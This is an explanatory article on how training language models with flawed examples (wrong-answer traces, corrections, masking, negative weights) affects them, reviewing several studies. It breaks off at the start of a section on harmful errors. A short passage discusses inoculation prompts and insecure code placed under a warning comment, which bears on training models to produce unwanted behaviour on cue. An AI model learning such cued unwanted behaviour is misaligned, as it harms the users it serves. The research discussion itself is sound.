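# When incorrect examples help to train a language model, and when they harm it

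## What a flawed example is and what training can do with it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the program picks a next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

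Training changes a language model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens of example text more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.02 adds about 3.9. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so training on a mistake makes the mistake more probable. For that reason, developers usually try to keep out flawed examples, meaning training examples that contain a wrong answer, a wrong step, a false claim or unwanted behaviour. But researchers have also included such examples on purpose, and have often ended up with better models.

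### From raw text to marked answers

Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the data and code for every stage are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic papers and other documents. Supervised fine-tuning then continues next-token training on example answers, about 2.3 million of them for the smaller of the two reasoning models. Many of these answers include a reasoning trace, the written steps before the final answer. Other language models wrote most of the traces.

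After fine-tuning, the Olmo team used 200,000 preference pairs. Each pair holds two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the better one and away from the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. In this stage the model being trained writes several answers to each problem, so any errors in the examples are its own. A checker marks each answer, and training raises or lowers the answer's probability according to the mark. For mathematics, the Olmo checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Other systems give a wrong answer −1, and *F-GRPO* (2026) lists both 0 and −1 as typical.

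### Kinds of flaw

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 17 pencils and gives away 20. How many remain? One solution reads: "17 × 6 = 112. 112 − 20 = 92. The answer is 92." The product should be 102 and the answer 82.

This solution has a wrong step and a wrong final answer, but a solution with wrong steps can still reach the right answer. The plan here, to multiply and then subtract, is correct, and so is the subtraction, 112 − 20 = 92. Another solution might make the same first mistake and then write "112 − 20 = 82", a second error that cancels the first. A checker that compares only final answers would reject the first solution and pass the second, even though the second has more errors. A "wrong-answer trace" is a reasoning trace whose final answer the checker marks wrong, whatever the quality of its steps.

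Calculation errors like the one in the pencil problem are rarer in real data than one might expect. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort wrong-answer traces into nine types of error. Calculation errors made up 27 of 3,660 traces on mathematics problems and 9 of 8,697 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects. Faulty logic made up 4,116 of the MMLU traces. The error in the pencil problem is easier to locate than most of these, because anyone can point to the wrong number.

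A false claim often has no steps. An article may give the wrong birth year for a composer, with nothing else in the text to expose the error. Unwanted behaviour need not involve an error. A program can run perfectly and still contain a vulnerability that lets an attacker reach the database, and a fluent, accurate answer can be abusive. A test of correctness may well pass such examples, because the objection is to what the text does.

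### Errors left in and errors put in

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Physics of Language Models* that a model may learn to write mistakes by learning to predict them in its training text. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites the rule of "garbage in, garbage out" and attributes invented facts and poorer instruction-following in models' output to low-quality data.

Filtering also took little effort for reasoning tasks. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write solutions to problems with known answers, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned on those and repeated the process. They assumed that solutions with right answers contain better reasoning, so nobody had to read the steps. This kind of procedure is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines as sampling several solutions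 per problem and keeping only those with correct final answers. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes the belief that grew up around this practice, that correctness is the main thing that makes reasoning data good.

Zelikman and colleagues noted that with filtering, the model gets no direct training signal from the problems it fails. Chandra and colleagues point out that the discarded traces may also contain sound steps and sensible ways of breaking up a problem. In the pencil solution, the filter discards a correct plan and a correct subtraction along with one multiplication error.

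The filter also misses some flawed examples. A flawed example that stays in the data by accident, unmarked and treated like any other, is a residue. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports a manual check of solutions that reached the right answer to multiple-choice questions about dates. The reasoning was wrong in 28% of them. Automatic tests of code leave residues too. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks whose hidden tests decide the reward. About a quarter of the distinct code changes that passed the tests were wrong. The audit also found that more than half of the 2,001 tasks whose tests were judged had a test that rejected a correct fix, so a set of examples marked wrong may contain correct ones. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *OptiMind* (2025) observes that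 in data on optimisation problems, such errors get into both the fine-tuning targets and the rewards.

When a developer includes an error on purpose, they know the flaw is there and often know exactly where. They can then add a correction or a label, or give the bad tokens their own weight, whereas an error left over after filtering is treated the same as the good examples. The Olmo pipeline filters out errors at one stage and deliberately allows them at another. Ettinger and colleagues filtered their fine-tuning answers, for instance by running code against test cases. For the preference pairs, they took the worse answers from a much weaker model and left them unfiltered, reasoning that an incorrect answer may supply a useful contrast.

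### One formula for all the treatments

A single expression covers nearly everything that a developer can do with a flawed example:

L = − Σₜ wₜ · log p(yₜ | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt (the pencil problem), yₜ is the token at position t of the answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that token based on everything before it. The cue c is text that the developer places before the answer. It may be a warning, an instruction, or a quality tag that marks the text as good or bad, or it may be empty. The weight wₜ sets how much the token counts in training and in which direction. A positive weight makes training raise the token's probability, so that the model copies it. A weight of zero removes the token from the loss but leaves it in the text that the model reads, which is called loss masking. A negative weight makes training lower the token's probability.

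Papers often use versions of the expression without a separate cue. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes many fine-tuning methods as such a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the whole sequence of training stages. Pretraining puts a weight of 1 on every token, and supervised fine-tuning puts 1 on the answer and 0 on the prompt, so masking is already routine for prompts. In the paper's form of reinforcement learning, a right answer gets a positive weight that grows as the problem gets harder for the model, and a wrong answer gets 0.

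Other forms of reinforcement learning also use negative weights. The Olmo system subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If six of eight answers to the pencil problem are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, study a simpler scheme that gives +1 to every token of a right answer and −1 to every token of a wrong one. They use each token's probability instead of its logarithm, which scales the weight by the token's current probability without changing its sign. Real systems also limit the size of updates and make other adjustments that the expression omits.

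Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that filtering amounts to choosing between weights of 0 and 1, and that no weight of zero or more can reverse the direct push towards a token in the text. They also note that in ordinary fine-tuning the size of this push is 1 minus the token's current probability. An error therefore produces a larger push in a model that gives it a lower probability. A model that multiplies well might give "112" a probability of 0.02 after "17 × 6 =", so the push towards the error is 0.98, compared with 0.5 for a model that already writes 112 half the time. The same property helps a model learn facts and methods that are new to it, and the loss does not distinguish these from errors.

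### What each treatment asks of the model

The table applies the expression to the pencil solution, leaving out the closing sentence for brevity. In every row, the model's input also includes the problem, which has weight 0.

| Treatment | Cue | Solution text | Weights | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | none | none | none | Nothing |
| Copy | none | 17 × 6 = 112. 112 − 20 = 92. | +1 throughout | Writing 112 as the product |
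| Add a correction | none | 17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 102. 102 − 20 = 82. | +1 throughout | Writing 112, then repairing it |
| Add a correction and mask the error | none | 17 × 6 = 112. No, 17 × 6 = 102. 102 − 20 = 82. | 0 on "112", +1 elsewhere | Repairing 112 once it is there |
| Train against | none | 17 × 6 = 112. 112 − 20 = 92. | −1 throughout | Making the whole solution less likely |
| Warn or tag | "This solution contains an error." | 17 × 6 = 112. 112 − 20 = 92. | +1 throughout | Writing 112 after such a label |
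| Ask for the error | "Make a mistake in the multiplication." | 17 × 6 = 112. 112 − 20 = 92. | +1 throughout | Writing 112 on request |

Training a model to copy this example teaches it the plan and the subtraction as well as the wrong product, "112". All three carry the same weight in training, and the plan and the subtraction make up most of the text. Whether the example helps depends on which part the model carries over to other problems.

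Retry data is text in which the correction comes straight after the wrong step. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, a special marker meaning "go back" separates the two. They raise the objection that a developer who wants the model to write 102 could train it on 102 alone. By the formula, though, retry data is not quite equivalent to clean text, even if the developer masks the error. From clean text the model learns the probability of "102" directly after "17 × 6 =", whereas from retry data it learns the probability of "102" after a wrong product and a sign that something went wrong, a situation that error-free text never contains. If the developer masked the error but the text had no correction, the only arithmetic left to learn would be how to subtract properly from a wrong number.

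Where the mask should go depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have one token for any number of up to three digits. The wrong number "112" is therefore a single wrong token in those Llama models, but three tokens in Qwen, where the first digit is correct, the second is the error, and the third follows the error.

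Training against the solution is negative reinforcement, an update that lowers the probability of an output marked as wrong. If the whole answer gets a single mark, the correct step "112 − 20 = 92" receives the same −1 as the faulty product. The update also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In the gradient analysis by Zhu and colleagues, lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the other candidates in proportion to the probability they already have, so 102 gains much only if it was already fairly likely.

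Warnings, tags and requests leave the weights positive, so the model still learns to write 112, but they change the condition under which it learns to do so. A quality tag also lets a user ask for good text later by setting the tag. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) makes a sceptical argument about warnings, using the example of a "DO NOT USE" comment above insecure code. Next-token training teaches the model what follows what, regardless of why, so the model learns that insecure code follows the comment. An inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour and appears only in training, uses this association by making the behaviour the proper response to the cue. All of these methods rely on the model behaving differently without the cue, which the loss on the cued text does not guarantee.

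The formula defines what a treatment trains the model to do on the training text, but not how the model will respond to other prompts. Copying one arithmetic error might make the model worse at multiplication in general, or the error might have no lasting effect among thousands of correct products while the model learns the sound method around it. In the pencil solution, one number is wrong and the rest is usable. With the insecure program, the flaw may be what the model learns, and with a wrong birth year, there may be nothing worth learning except the prose. Experiments are needed to determine which treatment suits which flaw.

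## Solutions with wrong answers that still teach reasoning

The simplest way to use a flawed example is to train the model to imitate it, with no label, correction or warning. Although this teaches the model to write the error, several teams have fine-tuned models only on wrong-answer traces and found that the models then solved more problems than before. On some tests, these models beat models trained on correct solutions. But the comparisons vary a good deal, and the errors are not always the main difference between the two training sets.

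### Wrong answers compared with human solutions

Chandra and colleagues took problems from four benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), MBPP (short Python tasks) and Countdown (a number puzzle). All except Countdown come with correct, human-written solutions. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The team randomly picked one of the model's solutions with the right answer and one with a wrong answer for each problem that had both. For the Python tasks, a wrong solution was a program that compiled but failed at least one test.

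The table shows the share of test problems that each smaller model solved after ten passes through one of these sets. The "before training" column gives the same model's score with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test | Model | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
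| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | – | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 0.06 | – | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | – | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.09 | – | 0.18 | 0.34 |

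On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.11 higher after fine-tuning on wrong-answer traces than after fine-tuning on the human solutions, and 0.09 higher after fine-tuning on right-answer traces. But traces can beat the human solutions without being especially good. Fine-tuning on the human solutions gave Llama-3.1-8B the same score on GSM8K (0.39), and Gemma-2-2B the same score on MATH (0.17), as putting four examples in the prompt.

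Each score is also the best that the model reached at any point in training, which favors runs with scores that fluctuate widely. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 0.23 with wrong-answer traces and 0.19 with human solutions, but its average score was lower with the wrong-answer traces (0.15 against 0.17). The ranking is more reliable for Gemma-2-2B. Over five runs with different random seeds, it averaged 0.162 on MATH with human solutions, 0.183 with wrong-answer traces and 0.223 with right-answer traces, with standard deviations all below 0.01. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the MATH problems before this training, and none of the three training sets changed its score much.

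Training on human solutions worked even less well in a study with harder problems. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers with a background in mathematics competitions to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. The volunteers then revised them three times to show more of the exploring and backtracking that goes into finding an answer. After training on these solutions, Qwen2.5-32B solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of 256 recent competition problems, depending on which version of the solutions was used. It solved 19.3% after training on 50 correct solutions to the same training problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built to write long reasoning traces.

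### Right and wrong traces from the same writer

Measuring the effect of a wrong answer requires comparing right and wrong traces from the same model. Du and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, which had written 512 solutions to each of the 50 problems. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions that ended in a properly formatted but wrong answer. It then solved 21.2% of the test problems, slightly more than after training on the 50 correct ones. When they took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, both versions scored 33.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger mathematics model without this kind of training, scored 11.7% on single answers and 16.1% by majority vote.

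The 1.9-point lead for wrong solutions is probably noise. The team also trained models on other sets of 50 correct solutions, with easier, harder or fewer distinct problems, and these models scored between 19.3% and 21.2%. With so few examples, the choice of correct solutions mattered as much as whether the solutions were correct.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran a larger version of this experiment, again with traces generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces with correct answers and, separately, on about the same number with wrong answers. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7 to 66.3 after training on the correct traces and to 63.1 after training on the wrong ones, so the wrong ones produced two-thirds as much improvement. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes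 from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition on which the two models differ by three answers.

The results of Chandra and colleagues also favour right answers when the same model writes both sets of traces. Training on right-answer traces gave better results on MATH, MBPP and Countdown, but not on GSM8K. Gemma-2-27B-IT produced wrong answers to only 594 GSM8K training problems, and the team drew the 594 right-answer traces at random from 6,913. The wrong-answer traces therefore came from problems that were hard for Gemma-2-27B-IT, while the right-answer traces came mostly from problems that were easy for it. The GSM8K gap for Gemma-2-2B was 0.02, or about 26 of the 1,319 test problems.

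The gap between training on right-answer traces and training on wrong-answer traces is by far the largest on Countdown, where the player has to combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Wrong-answer traces still lifted all three models above their earlier scores, but scores were about twice as high with right-answer traces. A word-problem solution with a slip at the end still contains a usable method. A failed Countdown attempt teaches less, because finding the right combination is the whole task. In one attempt to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, the larger model wrote that 63 − 6 = 57, never found a way to make 6, and submitted an expression that comes to 31.

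Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same game and found that wrong answers did no harm. They were studying why reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B to about 60% accuracy but Llama-3.2-3B to only about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing attempts, while Llama rarely did either. The team therefore first fine-tuned Llama on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these behaviors, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Llama then matched Qwen during reinforcement learning, and did just as well when every trace ended in a wrong solution. Traces with no reasoning, or with placeholder tokens to match the length, left Llama at 30–35%.

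In this experiment, the model only had to learn habits from the wrong traces, since it later learned from rewards which attempts reach the target. Chandra and colleagues trained their models without this second stage, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Wrong maths traces and tests outside maths

Tian and colleagues found the biggest advantage for wrong answers, on out-of-domain tests, which use a kind of task that the training examples did not cover. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, write traces for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics collection, and from MMLU. They marked each trace by comparing its final answer with the reference and discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens. This left about 3,600 right and 3,600 wrong maths traces, and about 8,700 of each for MMLU. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 for 20 epochs, or passes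 through the data.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5 on maths tests whether it had trained on maths traces with wrong answers or right ones. Its general reasoning score, an average of MMLU, the harder exam MMLU-Pro and a collection of varied puzzles called BBH, rose from 44.49 before training to 66.19 after wrong traces and 51.44 after right ones. On tests of planning and medical knowledge, it averaged 55.40 after wrong traces and 50.99 after right ones. Across the five models, wrong traces led by an average of 12.0 points on general reasoning and 4.1 on the planning and medical tests.

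The effect is much weaker in the other direction. After training on MMLU, models scored only 2.0 points higher on average in mathematics with wrong traces than with right ones, and Qwen2.5-14B did better with right ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.6 points higher with wrong traces, but most of that difference comes from AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems, where the two versions differed by four answers and had one try at each problem. On the general reasoning tests, which now matched the training data, all four Qwen models did better with right traces, by 2.3 to 5.0 points.

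The explanation that the team offers relies partly on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens v:

H = − Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as more tokens become plausible. The model trained on wrong maths traces averaged 1.01 while reasoning about maths problems and 0.92 on other subjects, compared with 0.75 and 0.67 for the model trained on right traces. When the models moved from reasoning to writing the answer on other subjects, entropy fell to 0.78 in the model trained on wrong traces and rose to 0.76 in the other. Tian and colleagues interpret this as the first model exploring widely and then committing to an answer, and the second overfitting to mathematics. The model trained on wrong traces also used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often and wrote fewer digits. When the team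 allowed between 4 and 32 tries at each out-of-domain problem, this model was more likely to get at least one try right.

These results show how the two models differ, but not why. A training set with harder or stranger problems could also leave a model less certain of its next word, whether or not the solutions contained errors.

### Whether the wrong maths traces were wrong

Tian and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge to sort the traces marked wrong by type of error. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths traces under "Evaluation System". According to the judge's instructions, printed in the appendix, this category covers traces where the reference answer is incorrect and traces where the checker failed to read a correct answer. By the judge's count, 71% of the maths traces marked wrong were right, and the other 1,061 contained a mistake.

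The judge may have labeled too many traces correct, since a fluent trace can lead a language model to conclude that the answer key is wrong, and the paper reports no human check of the labels. But even if half of those 2,599 labels are mistaken, more than a third of the traces in the wrong set were correct. Others were certainly wrong. In one that the paper prints, the model has to calculate a car's average speed from a distance-time graph. It reads each unit of the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20. The rest of its reasoning is careful, but because of this mistake it answers 64 miles per hour, twice the correct speed.

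For MMLU, the judge put 2,024 of 8,697 traces (23%) in the same category. The training set with the smaller share of real errors produced the 12-point advantage, while the MMLU set, which had many more, produced a 2-point advantage. The tests also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but one would expect the opposite pattern if models transferred better because they had studied mistakes.

The two maths sets may also have contained different problems. The appendix says that the traces should differ only in correctness, but it describes only a length limit and sampling in equal numbers. It doesn't say that each problem supplied one right and one wrong trace. Without this pairing, the wrong set would contain more problems whose reference answers are faulty or hard to check, while the right set would contain more problems that end in a simple number or formula. Twenty passes through such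 simple answers might leave a model poorly prepared for multiple-choice questions.

That last step is a guess, but the MMLU-Pro scores fit it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.6 on this exam before training on any of these traces, 32.7 after training on correct maths traces, and 53.7 after training on incorrect ones. Training on correct traces for MMLU questions, which are similar, gave 53.2. Maths traces can hardly have taught the model as much about law or biology as the MMLU traces did. More likely, it already had the knowledge, and training on correct maths traces did little to help it use that knowledge in an exam.

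Overfitting through repetition is another possible cause, and the paper reports scores measured during training that help to test it. The table shows the average score on the three general reasoning tests after training on maths.

| Passes through the data | Qwen2.5-7B, right traces | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong traces | Qwen2.5-32B, right traces | Qwen2.5-32B, wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
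| 5 | 48.7 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 52.7 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| 15 | 50.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The smaller model lost at most two points to repetition after the tenth pass, and the larger one kept improving to the end. The gap appeared within five passes and, for the 32B model, shrank slightly afterwards. Five passes is already a fair amount of repetition and could have done some damage by then, but the long training run does not explain most of the difference.

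### Weighting traces by progress

If right traces help inside the subject and wrong traces help outside it, a developer would want the benefits of both. Mixing the traces provides most of those benefits. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.60 on general reasoning after training on the right and wrong maths sets together, almost as high as after training on the wrong set alone.

Tian and colleagues improve on the mixture with a method called GLOW, short for gain-based loss weighting. It ignores whether a trace is right or wrong and looks at how much its loss fell since the previous pass. For trace i at pass t, with loss ℓ, the fall is

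Δᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ(t−1) − ℓᵢ(t)

and the weight is

wᵢ(t) = α · (1 − σ(β · Δᵢ(t)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every trace has a weight of 1 on the first pass. The constants α and β set the overall size of the weights and how sharply they respond to progress. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss did not change gets a weight of 0.5. If its loss fell by 0.1 the weight is about 0.23, and if its loss rose by 0.1 it is about 0.77. The weights are never negative, so the model still copies every trace, only with more or less force.

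The formula is based on the fact that a small training step changes a trace's loss by roughly the step size times the overlap between the direction that would help this trace and the direction in which the whole batch moved the model. A trace whose loss does not fall may therefore pull in a direction that the rest of the data neglects, so GLOW gives it more weight. But the loss can also stall because the model has already learned the trace or because the trace is too garbled to learn, and the formula does not separate these cases. Giving more weight to a trace the model has already learned does little harm, because well-learned tokens produce only small updates.

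Early in the training of Qwen2.5-3B, 75–80% of the examples that GLOW weighted most heavily were wrong-answer traces, though the share later drifted towards half. For Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed maths data, GLOW raised the maths average from 52.66 to 55.18 and general reasoning from 65.60 to 67.25. On the mixed MMLU data, it raised the maths average from 50.46 to 55.77. A round of reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems increased GLOW's lead on MMLU from 1.8 points to 3.7, with final scores of 76.47 against 72.82. These gains are useful, but those in general reasoning are small compared with the 14 points gained by putting the rejected traces back into the maths data.

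### Sound steps inside wrong traces

The most obvious explanation for all these results is that the work leading to a wrong answer is usually mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues checked this by hand on a tiny sample of ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer traces from each of two models. Of the wrong-answer traces by Gemma-2-27B-IT, six had only minor problems and four were wrong throughout. Of its right-answer traces, six were fully correct and four had faulty reasoning. For the second model, which has 14 billion parameters, seven of the ten wrong-answer traces had minor problems and two of the ten right-answer traces had faulty reasoning.

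One problem in the sample asks how many ways there are to choose four courses from six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. In the wrong-answer trace, Gemma splits the problem into the correct three cases but counts two of them as 6 instead of 3, so it gets 15. The right-answer trace counts the same case three times and happens to reach the correct total, 9. The filter rejects the wrong-answer trace, although a student would learn more from it.

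If the benefit comes from sound steps, removing them should remove it. To test this, the team asked Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions in which every step used invented formulas and bad reasoning. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and arrives at 9.26. The team mixed such solutions with right-answer traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

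| Training set | Score on MATH | Compared with human solutions | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.17 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Right-answer traces | 0.23 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
| Wrong-answer traces | 0.19 | +0.02 | 0.58 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 0.18 | +0.01 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.59 |

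The score fell steadily as nonsense replaced sound work. When every solution was nonsense, it fell below the 0.12 that the untrained model scored with no examples in its prompt, so this training harmed the model. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces worked about as well as training on a set in which a quarter of the solutions were nonsense.

Li and colleagues altered correct traces in other ways to see which features the student model needed. They replaced digits with random ones while keeping the steps in order, producing statements such as "1 + 1 = 3". They also shuffled steps, deleted them or swapped in steps from other problems, without changing the text within each step. The student model averaged 56.7 on the four maths tests before training and 66.3 after training on unaltered traces.

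| Change to the traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other correct traces | 44.5 |

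The team concludes that models learn the structure of reasoning from such data, and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The last row supports this well. Every inserted step came from a correct trace and made sense by itself, yet the model scored 12 points lower than before this training. Its solutions would include a "Case 2" with no Case 1, or propose a different approach before trying any.

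The digit results show that content still matters, however, and simple arithmetic explains the drop from 62.0 to 2.7. If 70% of digits are replaced at random from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because some replacements match it, and each other digit appears about 7% of the time. The original digit therefore remains the best prediction by a wide margin. When all digits are random, it is no more likely than any other. Random errors like these follow no pattern, so they largely cancel out over thousands of examples. An error that recurs in the same form, or that makes later steps wrong, gives the model something consistent to learn.

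### Closeness to the model's own style

Sound reasoning steps cannot explain why correct human solutions do so badly as training data. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the text being less familiar to the model. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on right-answer traces from the larger Gemma, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.57. People skip steps, vary their wording and use notation that the model predicts less well.

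The team tested the idea by having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps and final answer. On MATH, the paraphrased solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 0.17 to 0.20 and Gemma-2-9B's from 0.30 to 0.37. The 9B result was better than with either kind of model-written trace. On the Python tasks, the paraphrased solutions improved scores over the human originals by 0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model.

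It is less clear that familiarity was the cause. Rewriting lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems a small change for such an improvement. In the paper's example, only the rewritten solution, not the human one, ends with the fixed answer sentence that the prompt asks for, so some of the gain may come from learning where to put the answer.

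Familiarity is not enough by itself. The wholly flawed solutions had about the same starting loss as the right-answer traces, but the model trained on them scored 0.08 instead of 0.23. A model's own wrong answers should be the most familiar, yet Gemma-2-2B reached only 0.15 on MATH after training on them, below the 0.17 it got from human solutions. Llama-3.1-8B did better with its own wrong answers, at 0.20, but it reached 0.23 with its own right answers. Familiar style may well explain why model-written traces beat human ones, but it does little to explain why right traces beat wrong ones, since both have the same author and style.

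### Variety and harder problems

Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions help because they are varied. Correct solutions to a problem tend to look alike, whereas solutions can go wrong in many ways, and a model that sees many kinds of failure has to learn whatever stays useful across all of them. They support this with the loss curves, which fall more slowly on wrong traces, and with the range of error types that the judge found. But their maths data fit this explanation poorly, because nearly three-quarters of those traces fall into a category for answers that were not wrong. The team also did not vary the number of error types while holding everything else fixed. Du and colleagues varied the number of problems behind their 50 correct solutions, and the model scored 21.2% with 10 problems and 19.3% with 50, so that kind of variety did not help.

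A simpler explanation may be that the failed solutions come from harder problems. A model fails most often on difficult problems, so a filter that removes failures also removes difficult problems. This happened in *OpenCodeReasoning*, where Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to write programs for competition problems, together with the reasoning behind them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on 151,251 samples that passed their tests, on the same number that failed, and on the unfiltered set of 445,618.

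| Training samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failed the tests | 52.3 | 15.53 |
| All, unfiltered | 54.1 | 16.59 |

Training on the failing programs gave a score 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, and about the same score on CodeContests. The team found that the failing programs came from harder problems. Training on the unfiltered set gave the best scores on both tests, but that set was also three times as large.

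Du and colleagues found no such effect of difficulty. Training on fifty correct solutions to their hardest problems gave a score of 19.4%, and training on fifty to the easiest gave 21.2%. The results may differ because the two experiments differed in scale. Fifty examples can show a model how to work through a problem at length, and easy problems are enough for that. With hundreds of thousands of examples, a model can also learn algorithms and techniques, some of which appear only in hard problems. Ahmad and colleagues saw their largest improvements when they added more distinct, varied and difficult questions. In their experiment, filtering by test results would have removed about two-thirds of the samples, with the heaviest losses among the hard problems, and they released their dataset without this filtering.

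## Copied errors that do harm

Fine-tuning on flawed examples can also make a model worse. Chandra and colleagues saw this when they replaced sound solutions with nonsense, but harmful training data is usually harder to recognise than nonsense. To find out which errors do damage, several teams have added errors to training text without labelling or correcting them.

### Errors that spread through a solution

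Suppose a solution to the pencil problem reads "17 × 6 = 112. 102 − 20 = 82." The second step uses the correct product, 102, so the error in the first step doesn't affect the rest. In the earlier flawed solution, the second step subtracts 20 from 112, and the error carries through to the answer.

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared these two kinds of error. They wrote a program that does arithmetic by the school method and prints the intermediate values, such as each pair of digits, their sum and the carry, as a reasoning trace. For what they call static noise, they changed digits at random in the finished trace. For dynamic noise, the program changed some values as it produced them and went on calculating with the changed values. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 traces and tested it on 1,000 new problems.

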